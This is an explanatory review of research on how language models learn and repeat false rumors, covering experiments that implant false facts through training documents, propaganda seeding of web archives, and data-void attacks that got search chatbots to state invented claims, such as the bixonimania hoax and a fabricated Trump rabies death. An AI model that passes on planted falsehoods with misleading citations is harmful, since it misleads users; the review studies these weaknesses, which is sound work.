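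Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor correct answers more than their frequency in the training data would predict. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability each model gave the correct solution with the total it gave all possible wrong ones. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models gave it 59 percent, while the smaller three showed no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, even the largest model gave it only 49 percent.

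Consistency does not always protect an error, since the models slightly disfavored one false rule of a different design. These models are also tiny, and most of the text was mathematics. Still, the result suggests that training does not automatically penalize a false rumor when everyone tells it the same way.

In ordinary text, a false claim may also clash with other things the model has learned. This helps the model reject absurd rumors, but it can also lead it to favor plausible claims over true ones. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, so more training did not steadily improve them.

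### Whether the source matters

The source of a page can change the 90 percent figure. Suppose 880 of the 900 arson pages are on forums and 20 are on news sites, while 20 of the corrections are on forums and 80 are on news sites. The best prediction for "arson" is then 880/900, or about 98 percent, in text that looks like a forum, and 20/100, or 20 percent, in text that looks like a news site. The same model can therefore repeat the rumor or the correction, depending on which kind of site the surrounding text resembles. Later training on examples of careful answers may push the model's replies toward the news-site pattern.

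A model might also learn to take in new statements more readily from a source that has been right before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) describe a 2023 experiment that first demonstrated this. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training text linked aliases to people, and each of these statements began with one of two random strings that represented sources. Other training text contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with statements from the first source and never with those from the second.

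In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new statements from both sources, with no questions and answers to check them against. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The models also absorbed some of the unreliable source's statements.

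A model can also absorb a falsehood because its source is usually reliable. In a variant where one source was right 95 percent of the time and the other was wrong 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. Newspapers that repeated unsubstantiated stories after Hurricane Katrina would be like the reliable source.

Later researchers tried source labels on real web text, but they measured general learning and did not test rumors. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing each page's web address before its text, which helps a model tell a joke about Apple's Tim Cook from a biography of him. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the benefit comes mainly from grouping pages by source, so the model doesn't need to recognize a reputable name. According to *URLs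 Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with addresses learned as much from 60 billion tokens as ordinary models did from 100 billion, while quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later reported that finer-grained quality scores speed up learning.

Citing well-known institutions within the text seems to matter less. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on invented documents that all supported a false fact. They then rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, fictional ones or none, and found no strong effect on how far the models accepted the fact. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, where the labels predicted which statements would prove right. The invented documents all agreed, so telling good sources from bad gave the model no advantage in training.

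### How firmly a false fact holds

Slocum and colleagues mainly studied how deeply such training affects a model. For each of 24 false facts, they trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The trained model usually used the wrong temperature even in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

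Most of the false facts survived two kinds of challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue with it for four rounds. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law for gravity, were more fragile. When the researchers put a false claim in the model's instructions instead of its training text, the model used the claim but often abandoned it when challenged.

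Models typically absorbed the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For a fixed number of documents, more variety had little effect on answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts. A rumor that people retell as news, advice and personal stories may therefore influence more of a model's answers than one that they only copy.

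Propaganda sites can add tens of thousands of articles to the web archives used to train models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI companies use for training. The archive held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network, which publishes Russian propaganda, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew chatbots' answers, but their presence in the archive does not establish that a model learned from them. They sit among billions of other pages, and AI companies filter the archive before using it. Slocum and colleagues tested a more concentrated case, in which they trained a finished model on 40,000 documents about one claim.

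Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used a much smaller dose of a real rumor. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting one. Tian and Rizoiu trained some copies of a model on text that included 100 passages from the false posts, and others on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

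Of the 36 answers from copies trained on the false posts, 15 stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The count for the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across training runs. Thirteen of the 15 false answers were responses to prompts that never mentioned arson, so people could encounter the rumor without asking about it.

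Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that correctly gave the number 24 but called it "arrests for arson" still led to false arrest claims in 58 percent of answers. Passages that gave 183 but described charges led to none. An auditor who searched the answers for the false number would have missed more than half of the cases in the first experiment. (Tian and Rizoiu compare this with human memory, which keeps the gist of a story longer than its exact figures.)

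Training on a false fact can also do damage beyond that fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a made-up "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single invented fact became worse at telling the difference. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

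### Labeling a text as false

A model may learn a false rumor even from a document that labels it false. A note such as "this is false" is one sentence, while the account after it may run to hundreds of words, and training makes each of those words more probable. The network could in principle learn to produce them only after such a note. But if what it learns carries over to text without the note, the false account will also appear in ordinary answers.

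gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, tested this informally after reading a paper about "negation neglect". Training mostly ignored a flat statement that the document below was false. The model accepted the false facts much less when the note attributed the document to a known fiction writer, or had a credible expert call it false. gabeorosan's guess is that these framings look more like text the model has seen before. It is one person's experiment, but other results point the same way.

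Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random source strings with "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better when they asked it directly who an alias was, but not when they asked about details such as the person's country. Slocum and colleagues put the same meaningless marker in front of every invented document. The model then mentioned the false fact less often in unrelated conversations, but accepted it about as firmly. A meaningless marker is not a disclaimer, but the result shows that a label can affect when a model brings up a claim without affecting whether it accepts the claim.

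### Bixonimania

The best-known case of chatbots overlooking a disclaimer probably has little to do with training. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students how text from the web reaches chatbots. The condition supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a feature in *Nature*, her team began posting about it in early 2024, publishing two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed.

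The preprints contained many clues that the disease was made up. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that his university and its city don't exist. According to the methods section, the whole paper and its 50 patients were made up. The acknowledgments included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab, and the Sideshow Bob Foundation was listed as a funder.

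In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these replies were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discolored eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Other researchers later cited the invented work in a peer-reviewed journal, which made the condition look more credible. The preprint server has since removed both papers.

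Osmanovic Thunström had designed the project around training data, particularly Common Crawl, but the dates fit live search better. At most about four months passed between the first posts and the April replies. Training could explain the replies only if the makers had collected the pages, trained new models on them, and tuned and released those models in that time. Copilot was built around Bing's search engine and could find the pages at once. Osmanovic Thunström also recalls that the chatbots picked up her posts "immediately", which is possible with a search tool but not from a finished model's memory. The amount of text also fits search better, since her team posted four documents and even Tian and Rizoiu's small dose was 100 passages.

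Without exact posting dates, this is an inference. Asking the same models with search turned off would have been a better test. If the inference is right, the chatbots failed to use the clues while answering, in a data void where almost nothing else mentioned the condition, and the case provides little evidence about whether disclaimers work during training. Models trained since then may well have learned about bixonimania, but their training text can also include articles exposing the hoax.

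### Rumors settled after the cutoff

In the warehouse example, suppose the 900 arson pages appear in the first week and the 100 corrections a month later. A model whose knowledge cutoff falls between them has learned from all 900 arson pages and none of the corrections. With no other cue, its best prediction gives "arson" a probability of 100 percent, which doesn't change when the investigators report. If the early pages described arson as only one possibility, the model will keep treating the question as open. Likewise, if a rumor is confirmed after the cutoff, the model will keep calling it unconfirmed.

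A model can avoid the mistake by recognizing that an event happened after its training cutoff, but training on false reports can weaken this caution. Some of Slocum and colleagues' false facts were events dated after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The original model declined half of the direct questions about such events because of its cutoff. After training on the invented documents, it declined only a fifth. In a smaller model, the researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that separated most of the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. It failed on all of those dated after the cutoff, which nothing in the earlier training text had contradicted.

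A chatbot that searches the web can find a fact check once it appears, as some did in Full Fact's tests. A chatbot that answers only from its training can't give the correction until its maker trains it on newer text that includes it. Tian and Rizoiu trained models to give false capitals for certain countries, then trained them further on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts.

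Further training on true statements restored the right answers to direct questions, but was less reliable for decisions based on those answers. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards, using the model's yes-or-no answers to seven questions. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons but won only 10.8 percent of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never seen the false capitals won 88.4 percent after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as a rumor usually does, the corrected models won 82.7 percent.

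### Fact checks as training text

If training on true statements helps, published fact checks should improve later models. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports an audit of four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 81 percent of the fabrications and repeated 3 percent. The other 16 percent of replies left it unclear whether the claim was true. The models rejected claims 93 percent of the time when a certified fact-checking organization had debunked them, and 76 percent of the time otherwise.

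Judging by these percentages, only about 18 of the 63 fabrications had a fact check, so the comparison rests on few claims. Fact-checkers also favor clear-cut cases, which models might have rejected more easily even without a fact check. The evidence that training is responsible comes from an exploratory analysis, in which models echoed the particular vocabulary of published corrections when they had appeared early enough for the models to learn from them.

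The audit's most surprising finding is that even one fact check can move a model from hedging to outright rejection. The number of pages can't explain this, because adding one correction to 900 pages of rumor only lowers the rumor's share from 100 percent to 99.9. The models may give more weight to text that reads like a fact check, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did with text from a source that had proved reliable. A fact check may also prompt news reports that repeat its findings, which would add more corrections to the training text. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same text, but with only the fact checks removed from one copy's training text.

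## Does web search make a model more or less likely to repeat a rumor?

Web search makes a chat model less likely to repeat a false rumor once reliable pages have covered it, but it can make the model more likely to repeat it before then. Without search, a model has no information about a rumor that began after its training ended, unless the user mentions it. Search can return pages that spread the rumor as well as pages that correct it.

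### From question to citation

When a model searches the web to answer a question, a rumor can enter at every step. For example, if a user asks whether Tarnley Dam (an invented dam) is about to burst, the model writes one or more search queries, such as "Tarnley Dam burst", and a search engine ranks pages for each. Software then gives the model the text of some of those pages, or short extracts. The model may search again before it combines what it has read into an answer with links.

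The wording of a query affects which pages a search returns. Pages that repeat a rumor use its words, while an engineer's report on a dam rumored to be bursting might describe "seepage within normal limits" and never mention bursting. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2018, when the Vatican faced a scandal over sexual misconduct. Searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned separate groups of pages with different political slants.

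Ranking only orders pages, so some page comes first even if all of them are poor. Search engines also tend to favor recent pages, which helps with real news but gives an advantage to anyone who publishes before the facts are known. Chatbots seem to inherit these weaknesses. In NPR's propaganda test, AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them.

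The model then reads only part of what the engine found. An extract may include a headline about a crack but leave out the paragraph explaining that workers repaired it years ago. When the model combines several pages, copies of one post can look like separate reports that agree. The reader also loses some warning signs, such as a results page full of obscure blogs, when the model turns those blogs into a smooth paragraph.

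A page linked in the model's answer may be unreliable, and it may not even support the sentence beside the link.

### Questions about the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what search adds. For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected new articles from six regional services of BBC News, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. An AI model turned each day's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, or 2,100 in total. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, name or place. Six chatbots with web search answered every question, usually within a day of the article's publication.

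The chatbots chose the right option 88 percent of the time on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85 percent, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69 percent.

Suzgun and colleagues also turned search off for the American and Canadian questions. Accuracy fell from between 89 and 97 percent to between 51 and 61 percent. Even those lower scores flatter the models, since guessing alone gets one question in five right. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is

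a = k + (1 − k)/5, so k = (a − 0.2)/0.8.

After correcting for guessing, the models' accuracy without search drops from between 51 and 61 percent to between about 39 and 51 percent. With search, the equivalent range is 86 to 96 percent. Models without search did this well partly because much of each day's news continues stories already in their training data.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from failing to find the right page. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7 percent, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3 percent. These figures are approximate, because all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5 percent of the errors.

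For rumors, the most important errors come from pages about nearly the right thing. In one case, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors. Chatbots found English pages that gave 10 to 12 percent and accurately repeated those figures. Similarly, a model asked about a rumored new crack in Tarnley Dam might find an article about a 2019 crack and treat it as confirmation.

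Every chatbot did worst on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, where accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other five services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arises because the Hindi service covers more local stories, which chatbots get wrong more often in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favored English results. Turning search on helped least in Hindi, where GPT-5 gained 15 percentage points, compared with 31 on the American and Canadian questions.

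The multiple-choice format made the task easier, since the options included the right answer and indicated what kind of detail to look for. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues ran the questions both ways. Accuracy was 87 percent with the options and about 70 or 71 percent without them, depending on which AI model graded the replies. The questions also had accurate premises, and accuracy fell much further in a separate test with false ones.

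BBC stories are a favorable case for search because search engines index the BBC well and other outlets usually carry the same facts. Anthropic's Claude chose the right option 90 percent of the time without ever citing the BBC, which restricts automated copying of its pages. More importantly, a professional newsroom had already published the answer to every question. The study therefore measures how well search works after journalists have reported something, but people mostly exchange rumors while waiting for that report.

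### Supplying the right page

If finding the right page is the main difficulty, giving the model that page should remove most errors. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They asked 15 models to assign each claim one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or to answer that they lacked enough information. Some models could write out their reasoning first, and others could search the web. The researchers tested these more advanced models on about 6,000 claims.

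Each model's score is its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the six labels. For each label, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. A perfect model scores 1. Standard models, which relied only on their training, scored between about 0.1 and 0.3.

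Reasoning made little difference. Where it raised the score, the average gain was only 0.06, and one Gemini model scored 0.03 lower with it. This is unsurprising, because thinking longer doesn't supply a fact the model lacks. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and that of GPT-4o mini by 0.35, but lowered the scores of two Gemini models. The paper's abstract calls the gains from search "only moderate", which obscures how much the results differed by company. The Gemini models gave almost no links, so they may have hardly used search. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since released much better ones.

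The largest gains came from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, software found the most similar summaries, usually six, and gave them to the model. Macro F1 rose by 233 percent on average, which is large partly because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine summaries. The summaries also helped models that already had web search, raising macro F1 by 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for GPT-4o mini.

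However, the database held a summary for every claim in the test, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The software placed the right summary among the top six 98 percent of the time, so the models mainly had to recognize it and copy its label. The result is best read as an estimate of how well search could work if it always found the fact check. On the open web, search often missed it, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Without the database, the two GPT search models linked to the matching article in only 44 and 46 percent of their replies.

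A model can't use a database of fact checks to settle a rumor that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news, where a model might find only summaries of older, similar claims.

### Data voids

A data void, where reliable pages are scarce, corresponds to ambiguity in the basic law of rumor. People can often tell when they are short of news, as the workers at Ypsilanti could when General Motors hadn't explained why it was closing their plant. But a search engine returns results even when reliable pages are scarce, so the model has to recognize the shortage from the quality of the pages.

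News events often create data voids for a few hours. Guerra and colleagues describe one that followed the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. False claims blaming antifa (a loose movement of militant anti-fascists) and other left-wing groups appeared online before official information did, and people who searched for the town's name found those claims.

To measure how chatbots behave in a data void, Guerra and colleagues made up 56 harmless stories, such as one about why small aircraft are always red. They published one web page about each story, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the stories. In 31 percent of replies, the chatbot used the page's content, linked to the page, or did both, and most of these replies did both. The rate was 42 percent for pages on sites that search engines could find more easily.

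The chatbots used content from the pages in 29.6 percent of all replies. A chatbot can mention a claim in order to question it, but only 26.8 percent of the content they used came with a warning. They therefore passed content on without a warning in about 22 percent of all replies (0.296 × 0.732). The researchers found no large difference between the three chatbots, though they couldn't rule out smaller ones.

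This is the most direct evidence that search can make a model more likely to repeat an unsupported claim. The stories were new, so a model without search could not have repeated their invented details, though it might still have accepted a false premise in the question or made up details of its own. The researchers had chosen topics on which there was little or nothing else to find, so the 22 percent is not an error rate for ordinary questions. As an informal check, they attached one story to the heavily reported Epstein files. Its page appeared in only 11 percent of replies, as one would expect if competing coverage offers protection, though one story can't establish that.

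### One rumor, hour by hour

Search results can change completely within a day. Suppose that at 9 a.m. someone posts a photograph of brown water below Tarnley Dam and writes that the dam is cracking, when in fact workers are flushing a drain. The table gives invented but plausible counts for the first ten results of a search for "Tarnley Dam crack".

| Time | What has just happened | Repeat the rumor | Deny or correct it | Older pages |
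|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | First posts | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 a.m. | Posts spread, and small sites write them up | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 p.m. | The operator states that the dam is safe | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 p.m. | A local newspaper reports on an inspection | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Noon next day | Other outlets report the inspectors' findings | 1 | 8 | 1 |

At 9 a.m. the search engine hasn't yet indexed the posts, so it returns pages about the dam's history, including the 2019 article about a repaired crack. A model that reads the article's date correctly can truthfully report that it found nothing about a new crack, but a worried user might take that to mean the dam is safe.

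Two hours later, six pages repeat the claim, and all of them depend on the same photograph. A model that went by the number of pages would accept the rumor then, and also at 1 p.m., when seven pages outnumber the operator's denial. At that point the denial is a single sentence with no evidence, from a company that has an interest in calming people. The operator is in a better position to know than the person who took the photograph, but official statements can be wrong, as the mayor's and police chief's were after Hurricane Katrina.

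The newspaper's 6 p.m. report adds evidence, because its reporter has spoken to the inspectors and can explain the brown water. Four pages still repeat the rumor, so a model can get the answer right only if it gives more weight to the inspection than to the copies. By noon the next day, a model could also get it right by going with whichever claim appears on more pages. Someone who tested chatbots only then would find that search corrects the rumor, while someone who tested them at 11 a.m. could reach the opposite conclusion.

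If the dam really were cracking, the search results at 9 and 11 a.m. could be the same, and so could those at 1 p.m. if the operator hadn't yet noticed the damage. A model couldn't distinguish the two cases by ranking the results better or reading them more closely, because the evidence that separates them isn't online yet.

### The president and the rabies

DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature writes short answers above the search engine's results. In June 2026, it falsely reported that US President Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 and that Vice President JD Vance had died of the disease before him.

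The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes fake mourning posts, forged screenshots and comments from users pretending to discuss a real tragedy. WKNA49, a site that looked like a local news outlet, then published the story, and Search Assist cited its article. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI and took its story from the Reddit group.

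The WKNA49 article added no evidence to the Reddit posts it was based on. Suppose a report of someone's death is 100 times as likely to appear if the person has died as if they haven't. Two independent reports then multiply the odds that the person died by 10,000, but a report and a copy of it multiply them by only 100. For a post from a group devoted to making things up, the factor should be close to 1. It is unclear from coverage of the case whether the model read the posts or only the article.

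The answer's other citation was a real ABC News report. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the report was unrelated to the claim; it was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist always links to one or two sources. A reader who didn't open the links would therefore have seen the maximum number of citations, one of them to a national broadcaster.

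A data void can form around a single claim about a well-covered person, as it did here. Few people receive more news coverage than the president, but hardly anyone had published a page explaining that Trump had not died of rabies, because nobody outside the joke had reason to. A screenshot of the answer shows that the query was "when did trump die of rabies", which assumed he had died and closely matched the false article. A search for his recent public appearances would have shown that the story was false. A model can sometimes get out of a data void by searching for something the rumor would rule out.

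It is unclear how often the error occurred or whether a neutral question would have produced it. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists five models from other companies that DuckDuckGo uses, most of them small and cheap versions, but does not identify which one wrote the answer. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The AI search feature of another company, Brave, repeated the claim about Vance's death. According to Antipov, a Brave spokesperson replied that search engines are not oracles of truth and that users should check the sources themselves.

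### Flooding the web or filling a gap

Researchers disagree about whether pro-Russian falsehoods reach chatbot answers because propagandists flood the web with them or because reliable pages are missing. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, presents the case for deliberate seeding, describing the Pravda network as about 150 sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, aimed at search engines and AI models more than at human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles.

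Guerra and colleagues cite a study by Alyukov and others that reached a different conclusion. It connected the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids, not to the flooding of the web with disinformation.

NewsGuard's result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because every claim it tested had come through the Pravda network. If the volume of articles mattered much, chatbots should repeat the network's claims more often than other falsehoods. NewsGuard's monthly rounds in summer 2025 found repetition rates of 20 to 35 percent for false claims in general, so the rate of a third for the network's claims is not clearly higher, though the comparison is rough because the claims and dates differ. Guerra and colleagues' experiment is also evidence that volume isn't necessary, since one page per story was enough.

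The seeding can still do harm. Lawfare gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish fighter pilot who Russian state media claimed had died in a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The people who invented him created a data void and filled it at the same time, since there could be no reliable pages about him at first. Publishing many pages may also help propagandists indirectly, by making it more likely that at least one matches a user's question.

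The two explanations therefore combine much as importance and ambiguity do in the basic law. A chatbot can't retrieve false pages that don't exist, and false pages face more competition when there are plenty of reliable ones. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Search companies can remove propaganda sites from their results, but new sites can replace them. Journalists and fact-checkers can publish accurate pages about false claims, but only after learning of the claims and investigating them.

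### When search helps

Search helps most when reliable outlets have already reported the answer and the search engine can find their pages in the user's language. Suzgun and colleagues found gains of 31 to 46 percentage points under those conditions. Search does the most harm when the only matching pages repeat the rumor. Without search, a model would often have given no answer in such cases. NewsGuard found that non-answers disappeared over the same year that chatbots adopted search.

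Whether search reduces false answers overall depends on the mix of questions. Let v be the share of questions that fall into data voids. If search prevents b false answers per 100 questions outside the voids and adds h per 100 inside them, it reduces the total when

b(1 − v) > hv, or v < b/(b + h).

If b = 30 and h = 20, for example, search reduces false answers as long as fewer than 60 percent of questions fall into data voids. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured b and h on the same set of rumors. For most questions about the news, the share that fall into data voids is probably well below such a limit. For questions about a rumor in its first hours, the share could easily exceed it, since people turn to rumors when news is scarce. In that case, the model's best answer may be that it found no independent reporting, even if its search returned ten pages.

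## How do models judge the sources of a rumor?

When pages disagree about a rumor, a model's answer depends partly on who appears to have published each page. People also judge claims by their sources, which is usually reasonable because they can seldom check the claims themselves. But a page can imitate a trusted publisher by copying its logo, and even an honest newspaper can reprint someone else's mistake.

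### A BBC logo on WhatsApp

In 2018 a video reporting the start of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp. It had the BBC's logo and graphics, and an actor played the newsreader. A company had made it to see how its clients would react to a disaster, and the original on YouTube carried a notice that it was fiction. The WhatsApp copies lacked the notice, and the BBC had to issue a clarification.

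Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* and test how much more believable a false message becomes when it carries a news organization's name. They showed each of 2,580 British WhatsApp users a realistic mock-up of a message about climate change or voter identification. The message was true or false, and either carried a BBC News logo and link or named no source. Participants rated its accuracy from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"). The table gives the average ratings.

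| | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| No source | 1.84 | 1.65 |

Overall, the BBC label raised the average rating from 1.75 to 1.95. It raised ratings slightly more for false messages than for true ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. False messages with the label were rated about as highly as true messages without it. People who saw the label were also less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information. That could matter in a group chat, where the first challenge to a rumor is often somebody asking about it.

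These effects are small. The label explained less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy ratings, and all four averages were close to 2, which meant "I am not sure". The participants were also only reporting what they would do about an imagined message. The experiment shows that a false attribution makes people slightly less doubtful but does not convince them.

### Whose version a model follows

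In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran a comparable test on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event and asked it to choose the right one. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible, and the model could not have read about either during training. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each table to a source. If the model gave the first version a probability of p₀ without sources and p₁ with them, the effect of the sources was p₁ − p₀.

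The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Because the sources were invented, the models could not have known their records and were responding to the type of source. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which was the correct reply to most of these conflicts between sources, nine of the models gave it a probability of about 12 percent or less.

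With real outlets, the name can outweigh the article. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another. That is defensible, because an outlet's reputation is a reasonable tiebreaker when the stories are otherwise the same. But the researchers also used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which stories the models selected. Telling the models not to favor any outlet made little difference. (The task was to choose an article, so it doesn't directly measure which claims a model would repeat.)

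A model that relies on names needs a way to tell whether a name is genuine. Khan and colleagues found that models usually treat an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike if they look similar, which could help an impostor with a similar name. Models can also fail to recognize a genuine source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53 percent with the handle @apfactcheck. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing in the text confirms the claim. A chatbot with web search can at least compare the name on a page with the page's address, if its software gives it the address.

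Models also respond to cues that have little to do with a source's honesty or knowledge. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen and others in which models favored passages more relevant to the question. This can help a rumor, because pages that repeat it tend to share the question's wording. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability. The newest page about a rumor may correct it or repeat it.

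### Doctors' notes and Reddit posts

A text can also look authoritative because of how it is written, as the bixonimania preprints did. Mahmud Omar and colleagues studied this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* describes their test as covering 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. (A press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.)

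The models had to identify false medical information in three kinds of text. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, an article on HealthManagement.org, physicians inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. They also selected 140 false health claims from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third kind was short clinical scenarios, which numbered 300 according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

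In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that models given a neutral prompt accepted 46.1 percent of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9 percent of those in Reddit posts. Across the study's three datasets, they accepted about 32 percent. Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 percent on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25 percent. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent. Models tuned for medical use did worse than general ones.

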